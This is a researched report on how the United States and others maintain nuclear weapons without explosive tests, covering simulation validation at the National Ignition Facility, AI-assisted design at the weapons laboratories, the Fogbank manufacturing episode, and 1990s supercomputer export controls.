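In all these cases, officials who want to avoid a test stress how little is new. That is somewhat reassuring, but a design "based on" a tested one can be anything from a near copy to something only loosely related, and only people with security clearances can tell which. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts worry new American warheads could themselves lead to demands for explosive testing. A military commander who doubted that a new warhead was close enough to a tested design would have an obvious reason to demand a test.

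### Russia and China

Both Russia and China have introduced new missiles since 1996, but a new missile can carry an old warhead, and neither government says which tests support the warheads it now deploys. China has far fewer past explosions to draw on than Russia, so a new Chinese design is likely to have fewer tested relatives. China is also investing in laboratory experiments. Satellite images show a large laser fusion facility under construction at Mianyang, with an experimental bay about 50 per cent bigger than the one at Livermore, according to Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*

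The two countries may not have relied on simulation and subcritical experiments alone. Since 2019 the State Department has reported that Russia carried out experiments that released some nuclear energy. After Trump's order of October 2025, the head of the CIA wrote that both countries had tested, and Senator Tom Cotton called the tests part of their modernisation programmes. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Richard Correll, about to take over Strategic Command, told senators that neither had conducted an explosive test. They may disagree partly because they define a test differently. Until the disagreement is settled, neither country can be cited as an example or counterexample of fielding new warheads by simulation alone.

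### What the F-35 still had to fly

The F-35 fighter is a less secret case. Before approving full-rate production, the Pentagon wanted to know how the aircraft would fare against many modern air defences and enemy aircraft at once. No American test range could reproduce that combination, so the military built the Joint Simulation Environment in Maryland, where pilots in mock cockpits fought simulated opponents. They completed 64 scored missions in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. Delays to the simulator helped postpone that decision by about four years.

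The simulated missions supplemented real ones. Pilots still had to fly the aircraft in formation against the opponents a test range could supply, and to release real bombs and missiles. Engineers used measurements from these flights to check that the simulated F-35 behaved like the aircraft, and this validation was part of what took so long. If a simulated mission produced a surprising result, they could often send up an aircraft to investigate whatever part a range could reproduce.

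F-35 testers and warhead designers both simulate conditions that nobody can stage. But the testers can also fly the complete aircraft in milder conditions and extrapolate from the results. The treaty allows no milder version of a nuclear explosion, so warhead designers have to rely on experiments on parts and records of older devices. A new design's resemblance to those devices therefore matters much more to them.

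### AI in the weapons laboratories

This work now involves artificial intelligence. On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to link the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI tools. Most of the public information about it concerns civilian science. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects under the $5 billion programme, in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The programme had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

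In September 2026 the NNSA's administrator wrote that the programme would also be used to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. He also wants "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons beyond the program of record", meaning weapons beyond those already planned. His article, *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), says that the laboratories run a commercial AI model on classified computers that have no outside connection, with safeguards configured for national security work. Williams insists that AI may support the people responsible for a weapon but never replace their expertise or accountability.

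His main example is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped flight test vehicle that the NNSA (2026) announced in June. It is 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall and measures the heat and vibration a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Engineers used AI tools to design its internal structure, decide where to put sensors and other components, and improve its resistance to heat and stress. They then printed the body in less than six days. Designing, building and testing several vehicles took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, instead of the usual two years or so, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*.

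The NNSA says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, but Sandia's own comparison, two years against five months, makes it a little under five times faster. Neither account separates AI's contribution from that of 3D printing, and Sandia attributes much of the saving in time and money to printing the pieces together instead of one at a time. The work also started a month before Trump launched the programme credited with it.

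Aires Tide was built to be flown, and in May 2026 the laboratories carried out two drop tests from 32,000 feet (about 9,750 metres) over an Army range in Utah. Sandia says the 19 May test used a half-scale version released from a balloon. It calls the vehicle a concept demonstrator, not meant for production, and hopes the method will let engineers make flight tests more often. So the best-known AI design from the weapons laboratories is meant to collect more experimental data. Sandia's rocket flights serve a similar purpose. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes a flight in which engineers measured forces and vibration to improve their models.

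Quick design is most useful when a test can follow quickly. Engineers can drop a flight vehicle, find the fault and print another. If AI produced a promising warhead design in the same five months, the laboratories would still have to show that it would work, using records of past tests and the same limited experiments. AI might help analyse that evidence, but more new designs would also give reviewers more to judge, and some would differ more from anything tested.

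In the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress's armed services committees requested a briefing by 1 March 2026 on the laboratories' use of AI in designing weapons, making plutonium parts and improving warhead performance. They also asked how long a full-scale explosive test would take to prepare and what it would cost. It would be useful to know whether any AI-assisted design needs such a test, but the briefing does not have to leave a public record.

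### Did stewardship hide new design work?

In 1999, Greg Mello, Andrew Lichterman and William Weida argued in "The Stockpile Stewardship Charade", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the programme was really about designing weapons. They calculated that more than half of a proposed $4.53 billion budget would go to design-related research, weapons physics beyond what maintenance required, and production. They also quoted budget documents that listed "initial design and development of all new weapon designs" among the programme's activities.

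They proposed instead to inspect the weapons and remake worn parts to the original design, which they thought would cut the programme's cost by about $2.6 billion a year. Replacing a cracked part, they argued, gives more confidence than any calculation of what the crack might do. They thought the supercomputers the laboratories were buying had little to do with maintenance, since designers had created the existing weapons with far weaker machines. They also predicted that untestable innovations would reduce confidence in the stockpile, and that anyone judging the weapons would have to rely on faith in the laboratories.

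Several people with inside knowledge replied in Issues in Science and Technology's *Forum* (1999), though none wrote officially for a laboratory. Sidney Drell, who had led JASON's study of testing, objected that the critics had misrepresented its findings, which supported a broad research programme, including the new computers and the laser at Livermore. He denied that such research could lead to a militarily better weapon. He wrote that "no responsible weapon designer would certify" an untested new design, and that no responsible officer would deploy one. Bob Peurifoy, who had worked in the classified programme since 1952, added that laboratories should practise design to keep their skills, but that no new device could enter the stockpile without the president's authority.

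Frank von Hippel, who had worked in the White House science office when the programme began, sided with the critics. He said that nobody outside the Energy Department had conducted a significant policy review. Drell said that policymakers had heard from knowledgeable outside reviewers. Both could be right, because scientists can confirm that a plan is technically sound without asking whether the country needs it. Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, had also questioned JASON's independence, saying that Drell and many other members had close ties to the department.

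The critics' alternative is weak in one respect, because factories cannot reproduce decades-old parts exactly, as the National Academies later stressed. Somebody still has to judge whether a slightly different replacement will work. That takes some science, though how much is a separate question, and von Hippel thought the government should examine whether it could maintain the weapons without also preserving the skills to design new ones. He would have been more comfortable with a national policy forbidding the laboratories from trying to develop new types. The Clinton administration declined to adopt one because the Defense Department wanted to "never say never".

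The programme's official 1994 strategy stated that "No new weapons are being designed", but it also called for scientific breakthroughs that could support new designs if the country ever wanted them. Prager and Córdova Carrizales, who quote it, say the emphasis changed in 2018, when the first Trump administration's nuclear policy review rejected a rigid rule against new nuclear capabilities. They argue that the programme now fuels an arms race. Williams instead expects that the ability to field tailored weapons quickly will discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with novel weapons.

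The critics were right that the programme would preserve the ability to design weapons. Their evidence for a hidden purpose is weaker. It comes mostly from budgets and the capabilities of the new facilities, and by 2026 the head of the agency was promoting the design work publicly. Peurifoy's safeguard still exists, but it restrains the laboratories only when the president does not want a new weapon. Drell's safeguard depends on designers refusing to vouch for a weapon that differs too much from those they have tested. Former Livermore director George Miller, whom Prager and Córdova Carrizales also quote, says that tests never certified weapons, even in the testing era. If certification has always been a matter of expert judgement, the limit on new designs depends on what the experts are willing to certify.

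## When have simulations been wrong, and what do they need besides computers?

Expert judgement earns trust when experts make predictions that someone later checks. Without explosive tests, the best public check comes from the National Ignition Facility, the giant laser at Livermore. Scientists there used large simulation codes to forecast a result and then tried to produce it, but their first forecast was badly wrong.

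### The forecast that failed

The goal was ignition, the point at which a small fuel target releases more fusion energy than the laser delivers to it. The NNSA set up a campaign in 2005 to prepare for the attempt and run the first three years of experiments, ending in September 2012. According to *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, the aim was to demonstrate ignition by that date "if possible".

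Nobody had built a laser as large as NIF before, so the designers' models had to extrapolate from tests with an older laser that had about a sixtieth of the energy, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* They calculated that 1.8 megajoules should be enough for ignition. In the experiments, the fuel reached only about half the predicted compression, and the fusion output fell short by a factor of 3 to 10.

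Ten outside reviewers examined the campaign in May 2012, and Crandall (2012) summarised their views for the NNSA in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*. They praised the laser, targets and instruments, and did not blame them for the shortfall. The best available codes had predicted that the designs would ignite, or at least that fusion would start to heat the fuel substantially. But the experiments had reached 0.1 on the campaign's progress scale, where 1.0 corresponded to a megajoule of fusion energy. The reviewers considered this gap between the predictions and the results the most important problem, because scientists could no longer rely on the codes to choose the next experiments.

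The campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without achieving ignition or an intermediate milestone, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012). Installing equipment took about half of the three years. That left the scientists less time to correct their models, but it does not explain why the models were wrong.

None of the reviewers thought ignition was likely by the end of 2012, and they were right. Several were optimistic about achieving it within a few years, but it took ten, so they erred in the same direction as the codes whose failure they had just studied.

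Experiments gradually showed the modellers what they had left out. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) described simulations that included harmful effects identified since the campaign. These came much closer to the measured results, but the scientists had added the effects after seeing the measurements. Meanwhile, the laboratory kept changing its targets and how it used the laser. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy. When the scientists repeated it with the same design, they found that the outcome was extremely sensitive to small differences between targets and between laser pulses.

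This sensitivity is a major reason ignition is hard to forecast. Between August 2021 and December 2022, the laboratory raised the laser's energy by 8 per cent and modified the target, and the output rose 2.3-fold. Near such a threshold, a small error in a model's assumptions about the conditions can cause a large error in its predicted result.

### The forecast of December 2022

The later shot, on 5 December 2022, was the first to achieve ignition. The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the target released 3.15. A few days earlier, a team at the laboratory had told its leaders that the chance of ignition was about even.

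The team had used machine learning to combine hundreds of thousands of simulations with the results of past experiments, and had used the repeated shots of the 2021 design to estimate how much the outcome might vary. Human designers had already chosen the new target with conventional simulations. The machine-learning model estimated how likely their design was to succeed given ordinary imperfections.

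Published estimates of the new design's chance of ignition range from 48 per cent to above 70 per cent, so an even chance is the safer figure to quote. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports 50.2 per cent for the new design and 17.3 per cent for the 2021 design. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) gives 48 and 7 per cent. The abstract of *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (*Science*, 2025) puts the forecast for the new design above 70 per cent. Livermore's director said in December 2022 that the chance before the shot was better than 50 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition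 in fusion breakthrough experiment*.

One success is only modest evidence for such a forecast. A sceptic who thought the new design no better than the old one would have given it a 17.3 per cent chance of ignition. The team gave it 50.2 per cent, so the success favours the team's forecast by 50.2/17.3, or about 2.9 to 1. A failure would have favoured the sceptic's by 82.7/49.8, or about 1.7 to 1. The success also does little to separate a forecast of 50 per cent from one of 70 per cent, since it favours the higher figure by only 1.4 to 1.

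The forecast of the output was a stricter test. The team expected two to three times the 2021 record and got 2.3 times. Kelli Humbird, one of the modellers, still cautioned that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Kustowski and colleagues later reported that further shots also fitted the forecast. That is better evidence, although the shots used the same design and the forecasters were assessing their own work.

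The 2022 forecast was also much easier to make. Ten years earlier, the designers had extrapolated across a sixtyfold increase in energy. The 2022 team moved 8 per cent beyond a design that the laboratory had already fired several times, and they had another decade of measurements to learn from. Machine learning helped them use those measurements and attach a probability to their forecast, but we can't tell from this case how well it would have done in 2009.

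The laboratory has since repeated ignition many times and uses it as a research tool. In June 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026), a team led by Los Alamos obtained 2.4 megajoules from a modified target while testing a new way to expose materials to X-rays. But the simulations still have gaps. *Modeling Lessons from the Build-A-Hohlraum Campaign*, a 2024 conference abstract, reports that they could not adequately predict when the target would implode or what shape it would take. To match the measurements, modellers left about 20 per cent of the laser's energy out of the calculation, and they did not expect this correction to hold at other scales.

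### Why a good fit can mislead

A correction of this kind shows how large an error is but not what caused it. The 2012 reviewers had complained about a similar correction, which modellers had set as high as 60 per cent to make their calculations match the experiments. Better data on one material then reduced it to about 20 per cent. Modellers of the June 2011 shots likewise changed the laser power in their simulation until it reproduced the measured timings, as *A High-Resolution Integrated Model of the National Ignition Campaign Cryogenic Layered Experiments* explains. This is a reasonable way to study a past experiment, but applying the same correction to a new one is risky.

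A leaking water pipe illustrates the problem. Every time a company measures the flow, 10 litres a second go in and 8 come out. Its engineers do not know where the other 2 litres go, so they set their model to discard 20 per cent of the flow. The model now matches all the records, but at least three explanations fit those records equally well, and they imply different outflows once the company pumps harder.

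| Where the water goes | Output at 10 litres a second | Output at 15 | Output at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share leaks out | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| A neighbour always takes 2 litres a second | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Cracks open under pressure, so the loss grows with the square of the flow | 8 | 10.5 | 12 |

If the cracks are the cause, the company's model will predict 16 litres a second at the higher flow, but customers will get 12. One measurement at 15 litres a second would show which of the three explanations is right. Another hundred at 10 would not, because all three predict the same result there.

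The company could also be wrong for a reason not listed in the table, which is that models cannot include physics that nobody yet knows. Brian Spears, who leads Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's work on combining simulation with machine learning, made this point about fusion codes in the lab's *Cognitive Simulation* (2022). A machine-learning model trained on simulations and past shots has the same limitation, unless the missing effect already appears in the measurements.

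### What outside reviewers asked for

People in the weapons laboratories recognised this difficulty early. *Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Models* (Easterling, Sandia, 2001) argued that scientists should design validation experiments specifically to measure how well a model predicts. *Code Validation Experiments* (Los Alamos Research Quarterly, 2002) described three-dimensional displays that surrounded scientists with a simulated explosion, and raised the "daunting question" of whether the simulation showed what would really happen.

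In its *2005 JASON Summer Study Verification and Validation Charge* (2005), the NNSA asked JASON whether numerical measures could describe how far simulations and experiments disagreed, and whether those measures could show which experiments to do next. It also asked how the laboratories could make their codes less dependent on empirical adjustments. These were questions rather than findings, but they describe a sensible procedure, which is to state the expected error in advance, find the experiment most likely to expose a larger one, and replace fitted corrections with explanations where possible.

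The charge also included a question about how the programme could get weapon designers to accept its codes more quickly. Evidently, some of the people who knew the weapons best still needed persuading ten years into the effort.

JASON returned to the subject in *Hydrodynamic and Nuclear Experiments* (2011), which the government released with heavy deletions. The report distinguished simple experiments that measure one property of a material from combined ones in which several effects occur together. The combined experiments test whether scientists can correctly put together what they know about the separate effects. The panel warned that the combined experiments planned at the time would not be precise enough, on their own, to tell competing models of a material apart. A code could therefore pass such a test while using the wrong model of a material, just as the water company's model passed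 at 10 litres a second.

The panel therefore wanted the laboratories to prioritise the simpler experiments and to establish the scientific value of further combined ones before paying for them. It judged the scientific base of stewardship strong but found that the laboratories had not adequately prioritised or carried out the experiments they needed. Their 2007 plan was several years behind schedule. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on the Physics of Nuclear Weapons*, which announced the report's release, noted that much of the science of these weapons was still imperfectly understood despite more than 1,000 tests.

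In October 2016 the panel found that for every weapon in the stockpile "margins are adequate and uncertainties are within margins" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2017). But it expected that ageing and remanufacture might increase the uncertainties, and thought subcritical experiments could reduce them. The United States lacked adequate X-ray equipment at its Nevada site to see what happened in such experiments, and more computing power would not have made up for that.

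The forecasters at the laser learned within hours whether a complete experiment had done what they expected. The reviews do not provide an equivalent check. The weapons laboratories can make the same kind of blind forecast only for experiments on part of a weapon.

### Knowledge that people carry

Simulations also need people who know when to distrust a code. That takes tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Explicit knowledge can be passed to a stranger in full through a document or computer file.

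In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons depend on tacit skill, which people pass on by working together. If design stopped and no new generation learned the skill, it would disappear with its last holders. Nuclear weapons would then, in an "important (though qualified) sense", have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. The sociologists made the same case to the general public in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995), a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

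People disagree about whether this loss is welcome. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Others see it as a danger for a country that gives up its weapons but plans to rebuild them in a crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper by the analyst Ford, who warned that such a country might find its old skills "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence".

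The word "qualified" matters because the first American designers had no predecessors to learn from and still succeeded within a few years. The argument is more convincing for modern warheads than for crude ones, and it bears more on how much time and money a restart would take than on whether one is possible.

### Fogbank

The best-known American example involves Fogbank, a classified material used in some warheads. The NNSA needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead. In 2009 GAO reported that the NNSA no longer knew how to make it. The plant had kept few records when it produced the material in the 1980s, almost all the experienced staff had retired or left, and contractors had dismantled the main production facility.

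The agency recognised the risk in 2000 and allowed two years for relearning the process in a new facility. The facility opened about a year late. In March 2007 the staff found problems with their final batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The episode cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

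In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied having lost the recipe or forgotten how to produce the material, but admitted that retirements had made it harder to restart production. It also said that the new Fogbank was as good as the original, if not better. The Center itself argued that the auditors had exposed terrible management rather than a shortage of expertise.

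A lot of evidence points to bad management. The agency paused work at a small pilot plant for lack of money, although later work there showed that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product. It also set aside the idea of a substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier warhead project, the agency had warned that this assumption is often wrong. Better managers might have avoided the delay, but they would still have needed time to relearn the process.

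Fogbank is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge itself, because the plant kept few records and some of what was lost may have been information that somebody could have written down. The case also concerns manufacturing rather than design, and the agency recovered the skill within a few years. It supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's modest claim that restarting can resemble reinvention, even for a rich organisation that has made the product before.

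### Can software hold the skill?

The history of the substitute for Fogbank supports an objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi, because better software gave the NNSA a possible way around a lost manufacturing skill. In 2000, Los Alamos's simulations were too crude to show conclusively that another material would work exactly as Fogbank did, and the Navy preferred Fogbank because explosive tests had included it. By 2007, the simulations had improved enough for the NNSA to start developing the alternative.

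A code can store decisions that once depended on an experienced designer's memory, such as which effects matter and how large they tend to be. A new employee can run it without having made those decisions. At Livermore's laser, machine learning also helped estimate how much results from the same design would vary from shot to shot, which designers had found difficult. If this continues, retirements should matter less than they did in 1995.

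But software stores the designers' mistakes along with their skill. In 2012 the best fusion codes contained decades of knowledge and still gave the wrong answer. People discovered this through experiments, and then had to work out which assumptions to doubt. A user who inherits a fitted correction also needs to know why somebody added it and when it stops being valid. After the water company's engineers left, their successors would see the 20 per cent in a program that had always worked and might not know it was a guess.

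A code cannot make a material either. Even with a perfect simulation of Fogbank's performance, technicians would still have had to produce usable batches. Work in biology likewise takes laboratory skill as well as prediction. On balance, software reduces the experience people need for familiar calculations, but it helps much less with unfamiliar ones and with work done by hand. Software is also far easier to copy than a designer's experience, so putting more skill into a code makes it more valuable to anyone who obtains it.

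### Designers who never saw a test

A designer who was 30 at the time of the last American test turned 64 in 2026. Almost everyone who has seen an explosive test prove their prediction wrong has therefore retired or soon will, and their successors can only read about those errors.

The laboratories are trying to preserve what the veterans knew. Archivists at Los Alamos are digitising old weapons data for current researchers, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024). This protects recorded knowledge and would have helped with Fogbank if the plant had kept better records, but it cannot recover judgements that nobody wrote down.

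New designers need practice. In a 2011 report, JASON listed training the next generation among the main challenges for stewardship, and expected simpler experiments to help attract, develop and keep skilled people. The laser offers perhaps the closest experience to the old tests, with about ten full-scale fusion shots a year in 2023. A young scientist can commit to a forecast there and find out publicly that it was wrong. How well that lesson transfers to weapons is uncertain, because the assumptions that fail in a fusion target may differ from those that fail in a warhead.

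In 2002 the National Academies judged that having no new weapons to develop hurt recruitment and retention more than having no tests did. By that reasoning, the new American warhead projects should help the laboratories keep their skills. The projects also require designers who have never seen a test to judge weapons that may be less like the tested ones.

The retirements also change who reviews the codes. In 2005 the NNSA was still looking for ways to persuade sceptical designers, many of whom had seen tests contradict their calculations. Their successors have used the modern codes for their whole careers and may accept the results more readily. That would fit Fetter's 1992 suspicion that scientists might grow more confident without tests.

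## How did governments control exports of powerful computers?

A country needs a fast enough computer to run a weapons code. In the early 1980s only American and Japanese companies made the fastest computers, so their governments could hope to control who got them. The United States tried to do this for the next two decades, and it is now attempting something similar with the chips that run AI.

### From a deal with Japan to a measure of speed

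The American company Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s. Once Japanese companies could build them too, the American and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes this as the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers explicitly for non-proliferation. CoCom, an older committee of Western allies, already restricted sales to communist countries, and the new arrangement covered buyers elsewhere.

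The controls worked for a few years, mainly because a country could hardly acquire a supercomputer in secret. According to Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, supercomputers at the time were large, few in number and hard to run without prolonged help from the manufacturer. By the late 1980s, other kinds of computer were reaching similar speeds. American manufacturers, who also thought Japan enforced the rules more loosely, wanted their government to define "supercomputer" precisely.

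In the 1990s officials defined a powerful computer by its MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating estimates how fast a computer could do arithmetic if nothing slowed it down, so a machine rated at 2,000 MTOPS could perform 2 billion operations a second. Real programs run more slowly because processors have to wait for data. The rating is therefore a poor measure of how well a computer does a particular job, but a company could calculate it before a sale without knowing what programs the buyer would run.

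In 1992 the United States required a licence to export any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1993 the Clinton administration moved to raise the threshold that defined a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested that Washington had acted alone, and it would accept only 1,500. That figure also became the American licensing threshold in early 1994.

### Four tiers of countries

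In January 1996 the administration replaced the single threshold with rules that depended on the destination. Officials sorted countries into four tiers by criteria such as their weapons programmes, their own export controls and relations with the United States.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never |
| 2 | Much of Latin America, Africa, Asia and eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
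| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | From 2,000 MTOPS for military or proliferation users, above 7,000 for civilian users |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Always, and the government would normally refuse |

In 1996, an American company could ship a 5,000-MTOPS computer to the national weather service of a tier 3 country without a licence, after checking that the buyer was civilian. The company would keep a record of the date, the buyer's name and address, and the intended use.

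If a nuclear weapons laboratory in the same country ordered the same computer, the company would have to apply for a licence, because 5,000 MTOPS is above the limit of 2,000 for that kind of buyer. The lower limit would apply even if the laboratory said it wanted the computer for weather forecasting. Officials could refuse the licence, or approve the sale on conditions such as restricted access, inspection of the computer's logs, site visits or remote monitoring. The weather service would also need a licence if it later wanted a machine of 8,000 MTOPS.

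A company still needed a licence to export a computer below 2,000 MTOPS if it knew that the buyer would use it for nuclear explosives. The need for a licence therefore depended on what the company knew, or chose to find out, about its customer. Government officials had previously done much of this screening. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) pointed out that distinguishing a civilian buyer from a military one in China could require information that only the government had. The number of licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

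### American computers in weapons laboratories

Russia first tried to get powerful computers through official channels. In the autumn of 1995, two American manufacturers applied for licences to sell computers to the weapons laboratories Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. Press reports identified the companies as IBM and Convex and gave the purpose as pollution monitoring. The following summer, Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, asked Washington to discuss a much faster Convex computer and said openly that it would help maintain the nuclear stockpile.

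*Export Controls* (Johnson, 1997), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, reports his argument that Russia needed such computers because the new treaty would prohibit nuclear explosions. The United States was buying faster computers for the same reason. It was also willing to help Russia keep its weapons safe and secure, as long as the help did not improve their performance. But Los Alamos's definition of performance made it essentially the same as reliability, so a computer that helped Russian scientists keep their weapons reliable would violate that condition.

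A rule allowing only civilian use would have been hard to enforce. Officials at the American laboratories told GAO in 1996 that some civilian programs resemble nuclear weapons programs, and that a rigorous system of safeguards would need people with weapons experience to tell them apart. GAO also estimated that the Russian laboratories had no computer above about 3,500 MTOPS. The manufacturer later rated the largest version of the Convex machine at 22,275 MTOPS, more than six times that figure.

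The Commerce Department returned the pending applications without approving or denying them, which blocked the sales. In December 1996 the State Department told the Russian ministry that the sales were inconsistent with US policy. But Chelyabinsk-70 already had American computers. Silicon Graphics, a Californian manufacturer, had sent it four in September for $650,000 without a licence, according to the Arms Control Association. A European distributor had also reportedly sold the ministry an IBM computer for $7 million.

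The US government learned of the sales when Mikhailov announced them in February 1997, boasting that the computers were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. Johnson told Congress that Chelyabinsk-70 would have about 9,000 MTOPS if it linked the machines it had reportedly acquired, and that other purchases could bring the total to 14,000. The higher figure was seven times the limit for a weapons laboratory and twice the limit for a weather service.

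The head of Silicon Graphics admitted "serious judgmental errors" but said the buyer had mentioned environmental science and the company had not known the institute was a weapons laboratory. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, a non-proliferation group, disputed this in the group's *Testimony*, citing a company memo that gave the buyer's official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. The memo proves that the company had the name, but not that its sales staff recognised it. They could easily have looked it up, since a 1995 Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design site.

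In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million, only slightly more than the reported price of the one IBM computer. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved 16 IBM machines from Arzamas-16 to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

In China the main difficulty was finding out where the computers were and what they were used for. According to evidence in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), American companies sold China 77 high-performance computers without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997, all supposedly for civilians. One computer, made by Sun Microsystems and allegedly sold by a Hong Kong distributor, was found at a military research institute in Changsha, and China returned it in November 1997. Until 1998 China did not let American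 officials inspect the computers after delivery. Inspections could confirm where a computer was, but usually not what it was used to calculate.

Johnston also cites reports that Chinese buyers had bought computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the lower limit, and then added circuit boards to make them faster. When GAO asked US agencies about such illegal upgrades in 1998, they could not provide any evidence of them. But the agencies had so little access to the machines that this isn't very reassuring.

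Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that gave the screening back to the government. Before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, a company now had to notify the Commerce Department, and several agencies had ten days to object. If any of them objected, the company needed a licence. Officials also had to visit each computer after delivery. In the imagined sale, the weather service could still get its 5,000-MTOPS machine without a licence, but only if no agency objected after seeing the buyer's name.

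The administration opposed the law as an intrusion on the president's authority, and the industry opposed it as a burden. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reviewed 938 proposed exports to buyers believed to be civilian. By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers that no longer needed controlling.

### Who would have gained most

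The administration had relaxed the rules in 1996 without studying which countries would benefit. Scientists at the national laboratories had gathered information on how other countries could use fast computers to improve nuclear weapons without tests. But the Commerce Department told GAO that this information had played no part in the decision. In December 1997 a House committee ordered the Energy Department to assess the risk from machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS.

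The department finished in June 1998, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report with the same title, summarises the findings. The benefit of a faster computer depended on how complex a weapon the country was developing and, "even more importantly", on whether it had high-quality, relevant test data. The table lists the department's expectations alongside the number of tests each country had declared by then.

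| Country | Declared tests | Expected benefit from faster computers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 45 | The greatest potential effect, particularly if a ban stopped all testing |
| India and Pakistan | 3 and 2 | Better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, thanks to data from their May 1998 tests |
| Russia | 715 | A smaller effect because of its long testing experience, but more confidence in the stockpile's reliability |
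| A newcomer | 0 | Little, because it could probably build only simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate |

A country that has never tested a weapon has no results against which to calibrate a complex simulation, so a faster computer would only give it unreliable answers sooner. Russia already knew a great deal from hundreds of test explosions, so it had less left to learn. China probably ranked highest for expected benefit because it had enough data to make simulation useful and still had much to learn, though GAO's summary doesn't explain the department's reasoning.

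This was a problem for a policy based on speed. Machines as slow as 1,000 MTOPS, half the lowest limit for tier 3, could give India and Pakistan help they didn't already have. If test data mattered more than computing power, it made sense to guard the data and the codes built on them at least as closely as the hardware.

The study covered only nuclear weapons. When GAO asked how particular countries might use fast computers to develop missiles, conventional arms, or chemical and biological weapons, officials at the Defense Department and other agencies had no information. The Defense Department had still not finished its own study that September.

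### Why the limits kept rising

The limits for tier 3 rose repeatedly over the next few years, as this selection shows.

| Announced | Military users (MTOPS) | Civilian users (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years, mainly because chips got faster. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, above the entire range that the Energy Department had worried about in India and Pakistan six years earlier. A government that kept the old limits would have had to license exports of ordinary office computers.

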